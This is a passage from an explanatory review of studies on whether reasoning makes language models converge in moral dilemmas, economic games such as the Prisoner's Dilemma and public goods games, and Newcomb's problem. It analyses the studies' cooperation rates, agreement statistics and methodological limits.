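The two models that reasoned most also flipped most often. But GPT-5.5 flipped six times as often as Gemini while using about a sixth as many tokens, and five models are too few to separate the effect of the amount of reasoning from other differences between developers. Gemini's stability is also hard to interpret, because Madur chose the lightest settings available and raised Gemini's reasoning only from minimal to low.

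Asking for written reasons could have further blurred the contrast between reasoning off and on, since models often work through a problem in their visible answer when thinking is off. Madur limited this by asking for a structured answer with the verdict before the reasons. If a model fills in the fields in that order, its written reasons can't affect the verdict. Still, the prompt told every model to analyse the scenario carefully and justify its answer, which may favour easily defended verdicts in both modes.

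The statistical evidence for narrowing is also weak. A test on the number of agreeing pairs in the disputed cases gave p = 0.026, or p = 0.038 when Madur treated three versions of one story as a single case. But Madur made about 20 comparisons without correcting for their number. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, would require p below 0.0025. Madur therefore calls the result suggestive.

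Selection probably exaggerates the narrowing on disputed cases. Because the models reasoned only lightly, the test may also have missed effects that a longer chain of thought would have. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a comparable test at high reasoning effort.

### Same verdict, different reasons

All five models changed their ethical framework more often than their verdict when reasoning was on. Claude, for example, changed its verdict on one of the 100 scenarios and its framework on nine. Some of the 9–19% change in frameworks between modes is probably noise, because a model's framework label also varied on 4 to 22 scenarios across three answers in the same mode.

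The models didn't converge on one moral theory. Gemini labelled about 59% of its answers utilitarian with reasoning off and on, while GPT-5.5 remained the most deontological. DeepSeek's utilitarian share rose from 43% to 48% and GPT-5.5's from 30% to 34%, but neither change was statistically significant.

It is also unclear how well the labels describe the reasoning. Madur counted words associated with each framework in the models' reasoning text. The framework whose words appeared most often matched the label in 90% to 92% of cases for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. However, only 25 of Claude's 286 reasoning texts contained any of the words, so its low match rate may reflect plainer language.

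In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tracked changes of perspective within a single line of reasoning. They gave GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B 1,200 moral questions, mostly about everyday situations, and made them reason in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate it from several perspectives, and reach a judgement. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories.

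The leading theory, meaning the one with the most points, changed in 55% to 58% of moves from one step to the next, and only 16% to 18% of answers kept the same one throughout. If each step's leading theory were random, it would change in 80% of moves, and fewer than 1% of answers would keep the same one throughout. The leading theory typically had only about 35 points, against 20 for an even split, so even a small change of emphasis could put another theory in front.

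At the third step, all three models gave the most weight to utilitarian considerations, perhaps because the instruction to consider several perspectives encouraged them to weigh costs and benefits. They had diverged again by the final step, where GPT-5 gave the most weight to deontology, Llama to virtue ethics (which judges acts by the character they express) and Qwen to utilitarianism.

Their judgements weren't firm after this reasoning either. Huang and colleagues tried to talk Llama and Qwen out of 40 of their judgements, using three kinds of persuasion on each. The models reported changing their position in 68% of attempts when they had kept to one theory and in 88% when they had switched between theories. So even if training fixes a model's moral choice for a given prompt, a different prompt can change it.

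The study did not switch thinking on and off. In a separate experiment, six OpenAI models matched the benchmarks' labels 60.8% of the time with the four-step prompt and 53.8% with a free-form one. The gain disappeared when the prompt restricted them to a single theory. Models that match the same labels more often should also agree with each other slightly more often. However, the free-form answers could also contain reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

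The reasons models share may have little to do with thinking mode. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the moral principles that people and models select to justify their verdicts. Leading models' principles overlapped more with one another's than with those of human annotators, even where people and models reached the same verdict. The overlap between people and models was lowest for principles about duties, at 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1.

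### Who should get the kidney

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested seven models with thinking on and off: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, two versions of DeepSeek-V4, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They tested five other models in one mode only. In the main scenario, two patients need the same kidney and differ only in that one has smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs. The model can choose either patient or decide at random.

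The prompts asked only for ratings and choices, without written reasons, so the contrast between modes should be cleaner than in Madur's experiment. In both modes, the models usually chose to allocate the kidney at random. They did so in 82.6% of all trials, whereas 67.6% of people gave it to the patient without the harmful habit. Most models already agreed with reasoning off, and turning it on did not change that.

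The paper's groups with and without thinking contain different models, so the difference between their overall averages can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Configurations without thinking chose the patient without the habit in 24.7% of trials, compared with 9.4% for those with thinking, and these averages seem to show reasoning bringing models closer to a lottery. Llama 4 Scout, which Hosseini and colleagues tested only without thinking, chose that patient almost every time. As one of 11 configurations in its group, it accounts for about nine of the 24.7 points. The same group includes GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons by default.

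Reasoning had a clearer effect on judgements of responsibility. With thinking on, five of the seven models rated the patient as more responsible for the habit, the disease and the loss of the kidney. Ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose by an average of more than 0.7 points on a five-point scale, while those from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed about the same or fell slightly.

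Even if all the models' ratings rise, the models converge only if the lowest ratings rise the most. There is some sign of this for the disease and the lost kidney, where the ratings of configurations without thinking spread out below the human average, while those of configurations with thinking stayed close to it. However, this comparison again includes models with only one setting, and Hosseini and colleagues do not report how closely the seven models agreed in each mode.

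They argue that the preference for a lottery is a stable commitment to fairness, since models with thinking enabled often acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then set it aside for equal treatment. This fits the training view, though a written justification doesn't establish what produced the choice. The preference also wasn't equally stable in every model. In instant mode, Claude Haiku 4.5 decided at random in every kidney and lung-cancer trial, but favoured the non-smoker in 85% of hip-replacement trials, where smoking increases the risk of complications after surgery.

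### Does reasoning make models more utilitarian?

Reasoning could make models' choices converge by pushing them all towards the same moral theory. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl found that OpenAI's reasoning-trained o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to trolley problems than GPT-4o, and suggested that models with better logic might be more likely to use utilitarian calculation.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examines the claim with four OpenAI models and several versions of the prompts. Once the wording no longer interfered, all four gave utilitarian answers to the standard trolley problem. The original gap seems to have come from safety refusals rather than a lack of reasoning. On some prompt variations, the reasoning models gave utilitarian answers more often (43% and 71%), but GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning training, gave them most often (92%). Because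 these comparisons are between different models, they would be weak evidence about reasoning even if they had all agreed.

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 27 trolley-type dilemmas, many of them absurd, under ten moral instructions. They tested some of the models in both reasoning and non-reasoning variants. Reasoning raised the share of dilemmas in which Qwen 3 pulled the lever from 59% to 66%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's share also rose by seven points. Equal shifts like these need not bring two models closer together. They were also much smaller than the effect of the instructions. Across all the models, the share was 82% under the utilitarian instruction and 31% under the family loyalty instruction.

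*Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) posed six dilemmas to seven models. The dilemmas were new, so the models could not draw on published discussions of them. The models, usually choosing from four options, were unanimous on one dilemma and split 4–3 on another, about survivors facing starvation. Across all six, pairs of models agreed about 67% of the time. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning-trained model of the seven, sided with the majority on five dilemmas, as did four of the others. Claude 3.5 did so on all six and Gemini 2 on three.

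The audit concludes that reasoning improves ethical logic, but this refers to the quality of the models' explanations, not their choices. GPT-4o scored the answers for features such as depth and consistency, and longer answers tended to score higher. GPT-4 averaged 65.5 out of 100 with 529 words, and OpenAI's o1 averaged 89.0 with 1,512. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 wrote about the same amount and scored 94.8 and 93.2. Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may partly reward elaboration.

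The footbridge case gives no sign of a general move towards utilitarian verdicts. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), six models refused to push the stranger, one declined to choose and only Gemini approved. Of the five models Madur tested, only Gemini approved in instant mode, and it still approved when it reasoned more.

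## Cooperation and defection in economic games

Economic games state their payoffs exactly, so a model that reasons can work out what each choice would earn. Several studies report that reasoning models cooperate less than other models. This doesn't by itself show that reasoning makes models' choices converge, because models could all become less cooperative and still differ from one another as much as before.

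### How the games work

The table shows the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). The first number in each cell is player A's points and the second is player B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns A 5 points instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects.

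Repeating the game gives the players a reason to cooperate, since each can later punish the other for defecting. But if both know the game will last exactly ten rounds, an argument called backward induction removes that reason. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both players should defect then. Their choices in round nine can't change that, so they should defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round.

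The argument assumes that each player expects the other to follow it. But the partner might play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Against that partner, defecting in all ten rounds earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. The best strategy therefore depends on what the partner will do, even for a purely self-interested player.

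The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a shared pot. The pot doubles and the players split it equally, so each contribution gives 50 points to each of the four players. Everyone ends with 200 points if all contribute and 100 if nobody does. A player who free-rides, keeping their points while the other three contribute, ends with 250.

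### A common direction without convergence

Li and Shirado compared models with and without reasoning from four developers. Three pairs are separate models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The fourth is Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode off and on. Each played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and a one-shot public goods game 100 times. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who receives double.

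The table shows how often the models cooperated. Its last row, calculated from these rates, is the average probability that two models from different developers would make the same choice if they chose independently.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma, without reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma, with reasoning | Public goods, without reasoning | Public goods, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
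| Google | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| Highest minus lowest | 97 points | 96 points | 77 points | 93 points |
| Average agreement | 50% | 49% | 60% | 49% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in all eight comparisons, but the models did not converge. The gap between the most and least cooperative models stayed almost the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma and grew by 16 points in the public goods game. Claude and the OpenAI and Google models usually cooperated without reasoning, but only Claude still did with reasoning. DeepSeek's model usually defected in both conditions. Reasoning moved the OpenAI and Google models closer to DeepSeek's and further from Claude.

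This result depends heavily on Claude. Among the other three developers' models, average agreement rises from 35% to 88% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 48% to 86% in the public goods game, which would be strong convergence on defection. But Li and Shirado switched reasoning on and off in the same model only for Claude, and its cooperation fell by only four and six points. The large falls in cooperation all come from comparing different models, which may also differ in their training.

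A separate experiment gives better evidence that reasoning itself can reduce cooperation. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write a fixed number of reasoning steps before choosing in the public goods game. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation, by 57.7%. That request may have implied that the first answer was wrong, but the step-by-step prompt had no such implication.

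Reasoning made GPT-4o and Claude diverge in public goods games. Without it, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of games and Claude in 99%, so independent choices by the two models would have matched 95% of the time. When GPT-4o wrote out 15 reasoning steps and Claude used thinking mode, the rates fell to 33% and 93%, and such choices would have matched only 35% of the time. Each model is compared with itself, although the two comparisons add reasoning in different ways.

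The other games do not show convergence either. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of 100 points to give a partner who has none. Average gifts ranged from 41 to 50 points without reasoning and from 28 to 42 with it, so the range widened from about 9 points to 14.

Punishment rose with reasoning in some model families and fell in others. In one game, a bystander could pay 6 points to take 30 from a player who had taken points from someone else. OpenAI's punishment rate fell from 98% of trials for GPT-4o to 59% for o1, while DeepSeek's rose from 95% for V3 to 100% for R1. Li and Shirado also found that Claude punished more in this game with thinking on.

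*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. This supports the claim that reasoning moves models toward defection. It would be evidence of convergence only if cooperation rates also varied less among the reasoning models than among the models without reasoning.

Reasoning may also make a single model's behaviour more consistent. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models in four social dilemmas with and without chain of thought, and reports that in some games repeated runs differed much more without it. Llama-4-Scout was an exception in a trust game, in which one player risks money in the hope that the other will return some of it. Without reasoning, its cooperation rate varied little across three runs at each setting (standard deviation of at most 2.2 percentage points), but it averaged 10% with no past rounds in the prompt,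 54% with one and 7% with 40.

As with sharpening, more consistent behaviour within each model would bring two models together only if they settled on the same choice.

### Groups that contain both kinds of model

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, which ranged from all GPT-4o to all o1. After each round, the models were shown how many others had contributed. They were not told how many rounds there would be, so they could not use backward induction from a known last round.

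In groups of four, GPT-4o players cooperated almost all the time and o1 players about 20% of the time. Li and Shirado report average earnings of 3,932 and 740 points, which appear to be the whole group's gain from contributions rather than one player's total. Each contribution turns 100 points into 200, so four players who contribute in all ten rounds gain 4,000 points together. By that measure, the GPT-4o groups achieved 98% of the possible gain and the o1 groups less than 20%.

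In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 players, GPT-4o initially cooperated 95% of the time and o1 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 more, until the difference between them had largely disappeared and the group's cooperation rate was below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

The two models converged as they interacted, although neither changed how much it reasoned. GPT-4o contributed less when others free-rode, while o1 increased its contributions in response to those of others. Agents' first moves may therefore differ more than their later ones. Both models came from OpenAI, so the experiment does not show whether models from rival companies would adjust to each other in the same way.

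### Similar calculations, different levels of cooperation

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, which produced 826,990 decisions. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted opponents such as tit-for-tat, five times in each combination. The other nine, which were more expensive, played only the scripted opponents, once each. Most games had a known length of ten rounds.

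Affonso used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, to compare how much the models varied on different measures. The coefficient was 0.06 for coordination, the share of rounds in which two players' choices matched, and 0.11 for strategic depth. Strategic depth includes games such as guessing two-thirds of the group's average guess, where the answer is zero if everyone expects everyone else to reason fully.

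Average cooperation rates across ten games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso describes this as a 48-fold difference, but any ratio is large when the lower figure is close to zero. The 25 published rates have a coefficient of variation of about 0.5, roughly eight times the coefficient for coordination.

The contrast is large on both measures, though the coordination score probably understates differences between models. Whether two choices match depends on the partner as well as the model, and pairing every model with the same range of partners makes the models' scores more similar.

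Affonso attributes the similarity to mathematical and logical material that all developers use in training, and the differences in cooperation to each developer's own methods of shaping behaviour. This fits a combination of the accuracy and training views, in which models agree on answers they can calculate but differ in their preferences. But the study mostly compares different models, so it cannot show how either pattern arose.

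Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google also suggest that better reasoning does not lead models to the same level of cooperation. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's rate was 42 percentage points higher than Google's at the start and about 50 points lower at the end.

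Neither trend held for every model. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7% of the time, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The trends support the claim that new versions can behave very differently from old ones more than the claim that either company's models are moving steadily in one direction.

Two comparisons in the supplementary material come close to isolating the effect of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its standard version and 26.5% in its Thinking version. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it. In a third pair, DeepSeek V3 and R1, the models were trained separately, and R1, the reasoning model, cooperated more than V3 (36.6% against 31.0%). Across all three pairs, the gap between the highest and lowest rates was 11.3 points without thinking and 12.8 with it.

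Thinking increased strategic depth scores in all three pairs. It therefore seems to have improved the models' calculations without bringing their levels of cooperation closer together. But the two modes may differ less than they appear to, because the models could write visible reasoning before choosing even with thinking off.

Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't always improve strategic reasoning. In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimated how many steps of reasoning about the other player best explained the choices of 22 models in 13 one-shot games. Chain-of-thought prompting deepened the reasoning of some weaker models but could distract stronger ones. That would narrow the differences in depth between models, although some of the narrowing could come from regression towards the mean, as with Madur's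 disputed moral cases.

Affonso claims that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning capability. The table cited for this claim contains only averages for each developer, which cannot establish it. In a calculation from the published rates, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance between the 25 models. Random groups containing the same numbers of models as the developer groups would account for 25% on average, and the difference is not statistically significant.

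The labels for reasoning capability are also doubtful. Affonso's catalogue marks only three of the 25 models as thinking models. It lists Gemini 3 Flash as non-thinking, but de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, treated it as a reasoning model and ran it with thinking set to high. If some of the supposedly non-thinking models were reasoning, comparing the two groups would provide only weak evidence of the effect of reasoning.

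Differences between opponents also complicate comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated after its opponent had cooperated (92.8%) and rarely did after a defection (4.5%). Its opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, while Claude Haiku 4.5's opponents had done so in 50%. This is partly because only Haiku played other language models and partly because many opponents responded to the models' moves. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had still responded to cooperation and defection at the same rates, its cooperation rate would have been about 51% instead of 39.8%. That would have closed more than a third of the gap between the two models' cooperation rates.

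Prompts and payoffs can matter even more. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemmas but in only 12.8% of the first rounds of Affonso's cooperation games. Li and Shirado asked the model whether to "give" points to a partner, while Affonso labeled the options with neutral letters and announced that more rounds would follow. These differences or the mix of games could explain the gap, but greater use of reasoning could not, because both studies treated the model as non-reasoning.

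### The last round

A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate in the final round, since the partner has no later round in which to respond. Only some models defected in that round. The table gives cooperation rates from Affonso's ten-round games.

| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
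| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Only GPT-5 Nano's play matched full backward induction. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 defected in the last round but did not extend the argument to earlier rounds. Against a partner who rewards cooperation, defecting only in the last round is more profitable than defecting throughout, as the tit-for-tat example shows. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning training, so a model doesn't need a built-in thinking mode to defect in the last round.

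Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that Claude may not apply backward induction. Claude's habit of copying its opponent would also be enough to explain its cooperation in the last round. If 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine, its usual response rates would produce 57% cooperation in round ten.

De Melo and colleagues made last-round choices easier to compare across models by having every model play the same scripted partners. They used a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma and told the models whether the partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation. Half the partners played a generous strategy and half an extortionate one that exploited cooperation. A virtual face also showed the partner's emotional reaction after each round.

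The first experiment tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and the second tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Average cooperation became more similar between the two generations. The older models ranged from 42.9% to 56.8% and the newer ones from 52.3% to 56.7%. But in the last round with generous partners, the newer models were much further apart:

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
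|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 73% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 72% | 0% |

Based on these rates, two models from different developers would make the same last-round choice 68% of the time in the older generation and 33% in the newer one. Average cooperation alone would have shown convergence and hidden this divergence.

Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 26 of 30 last rounds when the generous partner had a good reputation and in 9 of 30 when it had a bad one. GPT-5.2 defected every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated every time. If the only goal is to earn points, defection is the correct last-round choice against any of these partners, so better calculation alone would have made the three models agree.

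De Melo and colleagues stress that the two generations also differ in training, size and safety tuning. The experiments differed too, because the newer models explained every decision, whereas the older ones gave explanations only in a separate set of runs. The convergence in average cooperation and the divergence in the last round are therefore differences between generations, and reasoning may have contributed to either, both or neither.

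### When cooperation always pays

De Melo and colleagues also used a harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does, and mutual cooperation is best for the pair. A player who cooperates earns 8 points if the partner cooperates and 7 if the partner defects, while a player who defects earns 7 and 3, respectively.

The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, even though every model had passed a quiz on the rules of the main experiment. They reacted to the partner's reputation, past moves and facial expression, although none of these affects which option has the higher payoff. For example, GPT-4o defected because a competitive partner had defected in the previous round.

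All three newer models cooperated in every round, so their choices always matched, whereas two models that each cooperated 60% of the time would match in 52% of rounds if they chose independently. The accuracy argument predicts this convergence when one option is better on any reasonable goal.

It is less clear that reasoning at the time of the choice caused the improvement. The newer models played the game once in each of the 18 combinations of reputation, strategy and emotion, with thinking effort set to its minimum. They cooperated every time, apart from one defection by Claude Sonnet 4.6. De Melo and colleagues infer that training may account for part of the improvement. Their inference is reasonable, but minimum effort still allows some reasoning, and one run per combination is a small test.

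Claude's lapse came after the partner had defected four times in a row. Claude wrote that defecting might prompt the partner to reconsider. Defecting would lose Claude 4 points in a round where the partner also defected, and persuading the partner to cooperate would gain it only 1 extra point in each later round, so the plan would have needed at least four cooperative rounds to break even. In a repeated game, a model can therefore argue against the choice that is best in every single round by claiming that a different choice will influence later rounds.

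Reasoning training was not enough to make other models cooperate fully. De Melo and colleagues tested six open-weight models, including thinking versions of Kimi-VL and Qwen3.5, and none always cooperated in the harmony game. These models were mostly smaller than the commercial ones, and some may have misread the images of faces, so their results do not isolate the effect of reasoning either.

### Whether a game has a correct answer without a stated goal

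The harmony game has a clear answer because a player who wants the most points for themselves and one who wants the most for the pair should make the same choice in each round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these two players should choose differently. In Li and Shirado's version, a player can keep 100 points or give them up so that the partner receives 200. Keeping them maximises the player's own points, while giving them away maximises the pair's total.

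Li and Shirado asked each model which option it would choose but did not give it a goal, and they told it that "preferable strategies" were uncertain. Claude's 96% cooperation rate and Gemini Thinking's 3% could therefore both follow from correct arithmetic, because the payoffs determine what each option would earn, but which option is better depends on the goal.

Reasoning can give a model a goal. In one of GPT-4o's public goods trials, the last of its five reasoning steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which the prompt had not asked for. If reasoning leads several models to try to maximise their own points, their choices will converge on defection, but their choices will diverge if one model does this and another decides that the group's total matters more.

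Even for players with a group goal, the choice researchers count as cooperation is not always best. In one of Affonso's variants of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector earns 7 points and the other player none, while mutual cooperation earns 3 points each. Two players who took turns defecting would average 3.5 points each per round, more than if they always cooperated.

Stating a goal is one way to test whether ambiguous goals explain the differences between models. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with a game in which six players each start with 40 units and contribute to a pool over ten rounds. Players never get their contributions back. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses their remaining savings with a known probability. When that probability is zero, contributing costs the player money and helps nobody.

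Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Four of the five contributed toward the group's target even when there was no risk. They still did so after the researchers made the wording more neutral, for example by removing the statement that the group "must" reach its target. Most models made fewer of these pointless contributions when told that only their own final payoff mattered.

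Stating the goal did not make most models respond fully to the incentives. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little when the risk was low and an equal share when it was high. Disagreement over goals is therefore only part of the explanation.

In separate questions under the original prompt, Huynh and colleagues asked which strategy would earn more on average: contributing an equal share and reaching the target, or contributing nothing and missing it. Contributing earns more only when the probability of disaster is above one half. Several models answered correctly both above and below that point, yet in the game they contributed almost the same amount in both cases, so the problem was not simply an inability to do the calculation.

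The Qwen and Grok versions in this experiment had no reasoning mode, and Huynh and colleagues did not compare the other models with thinking on and off. More reasoning might help a model base its choice on the calculation, as the newer models did in the harmony game. But when the goal is unstated, two models could both do this and still choose differently.

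## Newcomb's problem and games between similar agents

A stated goal does not always determine the right choice. In Newcomb's problem, the player wants as much money as possible and the arithmetic is easy, but philosophers have disagreed for more than 50 years about what the player should choose.

### The evidential and causal arguments

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, in 1969. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the usual version. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A highly accurate predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing.

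*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Nozick thought two opposing arguments about Newcomb's problem both seemed valid. One favors taking only the opaque box, because if a player takes both, the predictor has probably foreseen it and left the opaque box empty. The other favors taking both, because the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and in either case taking both yields $1,000 more.

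Evidential decision theory (EDT) turns the first argument into a rule. It treats each option as evidence about the world and recommends the one with the higher expected value given that evidence. If the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, the expected values are:

one-boxing = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

two-boxing = $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what a choice brings about. The choice cannot change what is in the box, so the probability f that the box is full is the same for both options:

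one-boxing = f × $1,000,000

two-boxing = f × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the value of f. Both sides calculate correctly, but they disagree about whether the player's choice should affect the probability they use.

Under a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), the player chooses the output of their decision procedure that would lead to the best result, given that the predictor has modelled that procedure. FDT also recommends one-boxing.

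The evidential calculation has a general form that applies to the other problems below. Let G be the value of the favourable event, here a full box, and let C be the cost of the choice that goes with it, here the $1,000 left behind. Let Δ be how much more likely the event is for players who make that choice than for players who don't. EDT recommends the choice when:

Δ × G > C

If the predictor has accuracy p, the box is full for a fraction p of one-boxers and 1 − p of two-boxers, so Δ = 2p − 1. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing whenever p is above 50.05%.

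### Asking models which they would choose

*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports an informal test from June 2025. Nine models answered "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" with web search turned off, and all chose one box. Mistral Small 3.1 first declined to answer, then one-boxed when told it had to choose.

The nine models included DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning-trained R1, and GPT-4o and the reasoning-trained o4-mini. These pairs do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because each compares two different models, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also explained their choices. More importantly, the models without reasoning training already agreed, so there was no disagreement for reasoning to remove.

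Another informal test, in early 2026, put the problem to DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max, Grok 4, Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. All seven one-boxed. The tester then asked whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1 million. With 99% accuracy, the evidential calculation now favours two-boxing:

one-boxing = 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991

two-boxing = $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001 ≈ $1,010

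For one-boxing to come out ahead, 2p − 1 must exceed 1,000/1,001, so the predictor's accuracy must exceed 2001/2002, or about 99.95%.

DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing in the variant. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini still one-boxed, although Gemini became much less confident. Qwen declined to answer this time. Among the six models that answered both questions, all 15 pairs agreed on the original problem, but only seven agreed on the variant.

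DeepSeek and Grok both calculated expected values of about $990 for one-boxing and $1,010 for two-boxing, but DeepSeek took both boxes and Grok took one. At 99% accuracy, EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend two-boxing in this variant, FDT because a procedure that takes both boxes earns more on average. Grok could be seen as more principled because it kept its answer when the prize shrank. But if its goal was to get as much money as possible, two-boxing was the better choice by its own figures.

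The remaining disagreement could have a simpler cause. The question did not specify the predictor's accuracy, so each model had to assume one. Claude assumed a reliable predictor and compared $1,001 for one-boxing with $1,000 for two-boxing, which favours one-boxing under EDT. DeepSeek assumed 99% accuracy. Two models that follow EDT could therefore both reason correctly and still disagree.

The original version is also a poor test of which theory a model favours, because much more money is at stake if EDT is right. Suppose a player thinks EDT is correct with probability c and CDT with probability 1 − c, and weighs each theory's recommendation by the money at stake. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing according to EDT, and $1,000 less according to CDT. The player therefore one-boxes if c × 979,000 exceeds (1 − c) × 1,000, which happens when c is above about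 0.1%. Philosophers dispute whether theories can be compared this way, but if models do anything similar, they could all one-box even if some of them are almost certain that CDT is right.

### Shared text, shared training or the right answer

The most obvious explanation for the unanimity is that the models learned from the same writing. They would not have learned to one-box from academic philosophy alone. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* cites surveys in which 31% of philosophers favour one box and 39% two, while specialists in decision theory prefer two boxes by 73% to 20%. On LessWrong, an online forum with many posts about the problem, a 2013 survey found 63% for one box and 7% for two.

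Some of the answers resemble LessWrong posts. GPT-4o and Qwen3 called the predictor "Omega", its usual name on the forum. But none of the nine models mentioned FDT, which is popular there.

The models may also respond to cues about whose opinion matters. In another informal test in 2026, Claude Fable 5 two-boxed under the standard wording but one-boxed when the prompt told it to set aside what philosophers think. If this result holds up, the leading models no longer all agree, as they did in the earlier tests, and a model's choice can depend on the wording.

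Later training is another possible cause. Human raters may prefer answers that sound cooperative, and a small bias in one company's models could spread to other models trained on their outputs.

The third possibility is that one-boxing is correct and capable models work this out. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, whose author favours FDT, tentatively counts the result as some evidence for this. But agreement among nine models is weak evidence because they may have learned the answer from the same source. If they had worked it out for themselves, they should also have handled the $1,001 variant more consistently.

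These tests cannot distinguish between the explanations. Both used very few answers from each model, and neither switched reasoning on and off. The questions named the problem, so a model may have repeated what it had read about it. The 2026 prompt asked for the models' "personal" answers, and two of the models ran in an account that may have stored the user's preferences, although anonymous repeats gave roughly the same results. The models also had nothing to gain or lose, so their answers may not show how they would act.

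### Understanding the theories and preferring one

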